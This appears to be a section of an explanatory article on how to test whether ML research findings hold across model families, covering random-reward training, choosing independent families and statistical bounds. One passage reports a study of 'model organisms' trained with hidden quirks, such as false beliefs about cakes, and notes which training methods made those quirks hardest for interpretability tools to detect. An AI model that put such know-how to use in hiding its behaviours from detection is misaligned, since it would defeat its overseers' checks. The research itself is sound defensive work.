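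A third explanation is the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason why random rewards could help even without contamination. As Mao and colleagues describe it, a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by accident. Mao and colleagues tested whether this was enough by training two OLMo 2 checkpoints on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the gain depends on something about the checkpoint besides the answers it trains on. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and treats the question as open.

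| Family | Effect of random rewards | Contribution to the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | Large gain on MATH-500, no reliable gain on new multi-step arithmetic | The original effect and signs of memorized tests |
| Llama 3 | Mostly flat or worse | A comparison model that had barely memorized the tests |
| OLMo 2 | Flat in the finished base model, large gains in some runs from midtraining checkpoints | Evidence that the training worked with correct rewards, and later that gains don't require memorized questions |
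| Olmo 3 | No gain on the developers' benchmarks, gains on new problems late in midtraining | A test of the contamination account on searchable data |

Tests on other model families quickly showed that Qwen's gains were not evidence that random rewards teach reasoning in general. Finding the cause of the gains has taken much longer. People also applied the contamination explanation too broadly, extending it to every such gain after testing it on only a few models.

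### Changing the base model from OLMo to Gemma

Interpretability tools need the same check. Researchers often test them on model organisms, models trained to show some odd or unwanted behavior that the tool should detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms from OLMo2-1B and Google's gemma-3-1b-it. Each had one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts.

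The researchers instilled the quirks with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. How well each tool worked depended strongly on the training method.

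Szablewski and colleagues trained the OLMo cake models with three different data orders and got nearly the same scores. They only had the resources to test this on one quirk, which the tools generally detected poorly, so the scores had little room to vary.

Switching to Gemma made more difference. The ranking of training methods by ease of detection stayed much the same for the Italian food quirk but changed substantially for the cake quirk. The paper attributes this to architecture, but OLMo and Gemma also come from different developers and differ in training data and post-training, so it is safer to call it a difference between families.

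One result did hold in both families. When the researchers blended the quirk into a standard DPO stage instead of adding it afterward, it was almost always the hardest or second hardest to detect with activation oracles and steering. This is more useful than any single ranking, though it comes from only two families of very small models.

### Choosing an independent family

The third family should have a different developer, training corpus, tokenizer and source of post-training data. A different tokenizer is particularly important for findings about single words. If "Wait" is one token in both original models, a direction that promotes it might partly depend on the word being a single token. Testing a model whose tokenizer splits the word would show whether it does.

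Full independence is unrealistic, because most developers collect text from the same public web. Post-training is often a bigger problem. Qwen is a less independent check on Olmo 3 than it may appear, because Alibaba's models supplied reasoning traces and preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think. During its reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B scored answers to general chat prompts between 0 and 1. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B also helped select the prompts. Ettinger and colleagues had it answer some of the candidates and dropped those on which its answers matched the reference too poorly or too well.

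Agreement between Olmo 3 Think and Qwen 3 could therefore come from Qwen's scores as well as its text. Qwen is a much better check on findings from the end of Olmo 3's pretraining, before these stages. Other reasoning models have connections to Olmo 3 too:

| Candidate | Developer of the base model | Known connection to Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | Wrote preference answers and judged chat answers; the related QwQ-32B wrote reasoning traces |
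| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Meta | Learned from DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote traces for Olmo 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of Olmo 3's midtraining traces |
| K2-Horizon 7B | Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | A later DeepSeek model wrote part of its fine-tuning data |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | The Swiss Apertus team | Researchers can look for one in its published SFT mix and preference pairs |

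As the second row shows, the reasoning models in Olmo 3 and in the Llama pair that Ward and Venhoff studied both imitated R1, which is easy to miss because the pairs otherwise seem unrelated. Agreement between them would be decent evidence that the finding doesn't depend on the pretraining corpus, but it could still depend on R1's style.

A researcher can avoid some of these connections by comparing models that learned to reason without a post-training teacher, such as Olmo 3's RL-Zero Math and Open-Reasoner-Zero. These two still share some training data, because Ettinger and colleagues drew part of the RL-Zero dataset from Open-Reasoner-Zero's. For most questions about internal mechanisms, this overlap is probably less worrying than a shared teacher.

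The right choice also depends on which alternative explanation the researcher suspects. If she thinks R1's style produced her finding, she should choose a family that never learned from R1, even if its corpus overlaps with Olmo 3's. If she suspects the corpus instead, she can use a family that learned from R1, as long as it was trained on a different corpus.

### Fixing the prediction in advance

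Suppose a researcher tests each of a new model's 32 layers for a direction that causes backtracking, using the usual 5% significance level. If the layers were independent, she would have an 81% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95³²). Neighboring layers are closely related, so the true chance is lower, but testing every layer still makes it too easy to find an apparent success by chance.

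A layer rule solves most of this. Llama's direction works best after layer 10 of 32, so in a 28-layer model she should test layer 9, the nearest equivalent. If she also tests layers 8 and 10, the chance of a false positive is at most 14% for independent tests, and she can bring it down to 5% with a stricter significance level. The rule makes the direction's position part of her claim. Because the positions of heads varied so much in Trott's study, she might prefer a wider range of layers with a correspondingly stricter level.

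She should also decide in advance how large the effect has to be. A complete prediction might be that adding the direction at layer 9, scaled to the typical length of the activations there, will raise the rate of backtracking at least half as much as it did in Llama. The increase should also be larger than those produced by 95 of 100 random directions of the same length. She needs the random directions because Ward and colleagues found that noise also makes a model write "Wait" more often.

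The prediction should also specify the prompts, the text used to fit the tools and the rule for counting a backtrack. If the new model writes "Hmm, but" where Llama writes "Wait", a search for "Wait" alone will miss the effect. She can find the new model's expressions for changing course in its ordinary output, as long as she looks before steering it.

If the prediction fails, she can still search the other layers. But anything she finds that way is a new hypothesis that she needs to test on another model.

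### What three successes prove

Suppose the effect appears in all three families she tests. Let *p* be the share of all model families that show it. If the three were independent random draws, the probability of three successes would be *p*³. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p*³ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37

Three successes out of three are therefore compatible with an effect that nearly two thirds of families lack. The bound rises slowly with more families:

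| Successes without a failure | 95% lower bound on the share of families |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

These are one-sided bounds. The two-sided interval that Mao and colleagues use for success rates would have a lower bound of 29% for three successes.

Even a lower bound of 37% is usually too high. The family in which she discovered the effect doesn't count as a test, because she would have had nothing to report if the effect hadn't appeared there. That leaves two successes and a lower bound of 22%. The families also aren't independent. If all three learned to reason from the same teacher model, the result may be closer to one success than three. Nor are the families chosen at random. As Trott points out, the available models reflect particular research and commercial interests, so they aren't a representative sample of the models people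 could train.

A lower bound is a pessimistic summary, though. If every value of *p* is considered equally likely at the start, then after three independent successes the next family has an 80% chance of showing the effect. A good reason to expect the mechanism can justify more confidence, as with induction heads, which help with nearly any text. So after three successes it is reasonable to expect a fourth, but they don't support a claim about language models in general, and it is more accurate to name the families tested.

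One convincing failure refutes the claim that every family has the effect. It doesn't refute the claim that most do, but two successes out of three support that claim only weakly, because they give a lower bound of about 14% on the share of families with the effect.

### When the check fails

A negative result in the third family may mean the effect is absent there, but it could also occur because the tool fitted badly, the model was too weak, or there were too few runs.

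A researcher can check the tool by using it to find something the model must represent. Near the last layer, for example, a lens should usually recover the word the model is about to write. The Jacobian lens shows why this check matters. An attempt to replicate it on GPT-2 failed, but the result depended heavily on how many early positions the fit skipped, and the same kind of lens worked well in the five families that Murphy and Brostow studied.

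The two tests measured different things, so this doesn't show that the GPT-2 result was wrong. It does suggest that the lens isn't limited to Claude, the model Anthropic developed it for. If a tool fails on the easy test, the researcher should adjust its settings using only that test, then keep them fixed when she returns to her actual question.

A weak model's failure to reproduce a finding is harder to interpret. A model that never corrects itself, for example, can't be used to study the mechanism behind backtracking. In training experiments, correct rewards test whether the model can learn the task at all. OLMo 2 improved with correct rewards on mathematics, so its failure to benefit from random ones was informative. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues on new arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct couldn't beat the best of its 16 attempts before training even with correct rewards,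 so we learn much less from its failure with random rewards there.

Models with the same accuracy may not be equally capable of learning. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the earlier checkpoint's best run reached 8.5% and the later one's reached 55%. Differences like this don't show up in scores near zero, so it is better to match models on an easier test.

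Testing two sizes within the family where the finding failed can also help. If the larger model shows the effect and the smaller one doesn't, the problem is probably ability or size. Testing five models that each have a different size and developer can't separate the effect of size from that of developer, even if the results line up with size.

Chance is a particular concern when an effect appears in only some training runs. Half of the runs started from the OLMo 2 checkpoint with the largest average gain ended with high scores, so a researcher who trained only one would have had an even chance of missing the effect. Mao and colleagues calculate that even eight failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 37%. Chance matters less for steering a finished model, where a researcher can repeat the test with little compute, than for anything that requires new training.

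If the tool works, the model is capable and there are enough runs, the model probably lacks the effect in the form she predicted. The function may still exist elsewhere in the model, or the model may do the same thing in another way, as the two Qwen models did with code. In the first case, for example, she can report a functional match with a positional failure, which is more useful than "partly replicated".

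When both families are fully open, she can also investigate why they differ. If backtracking directions depend on training on text in which writers change their minds, she could count such corrections in the two training mixes to check whether the family that lacks the direction has fewer of them. She could then count the corrections in another open family's training mix and predict whether its models have the direction before she looks inside them.
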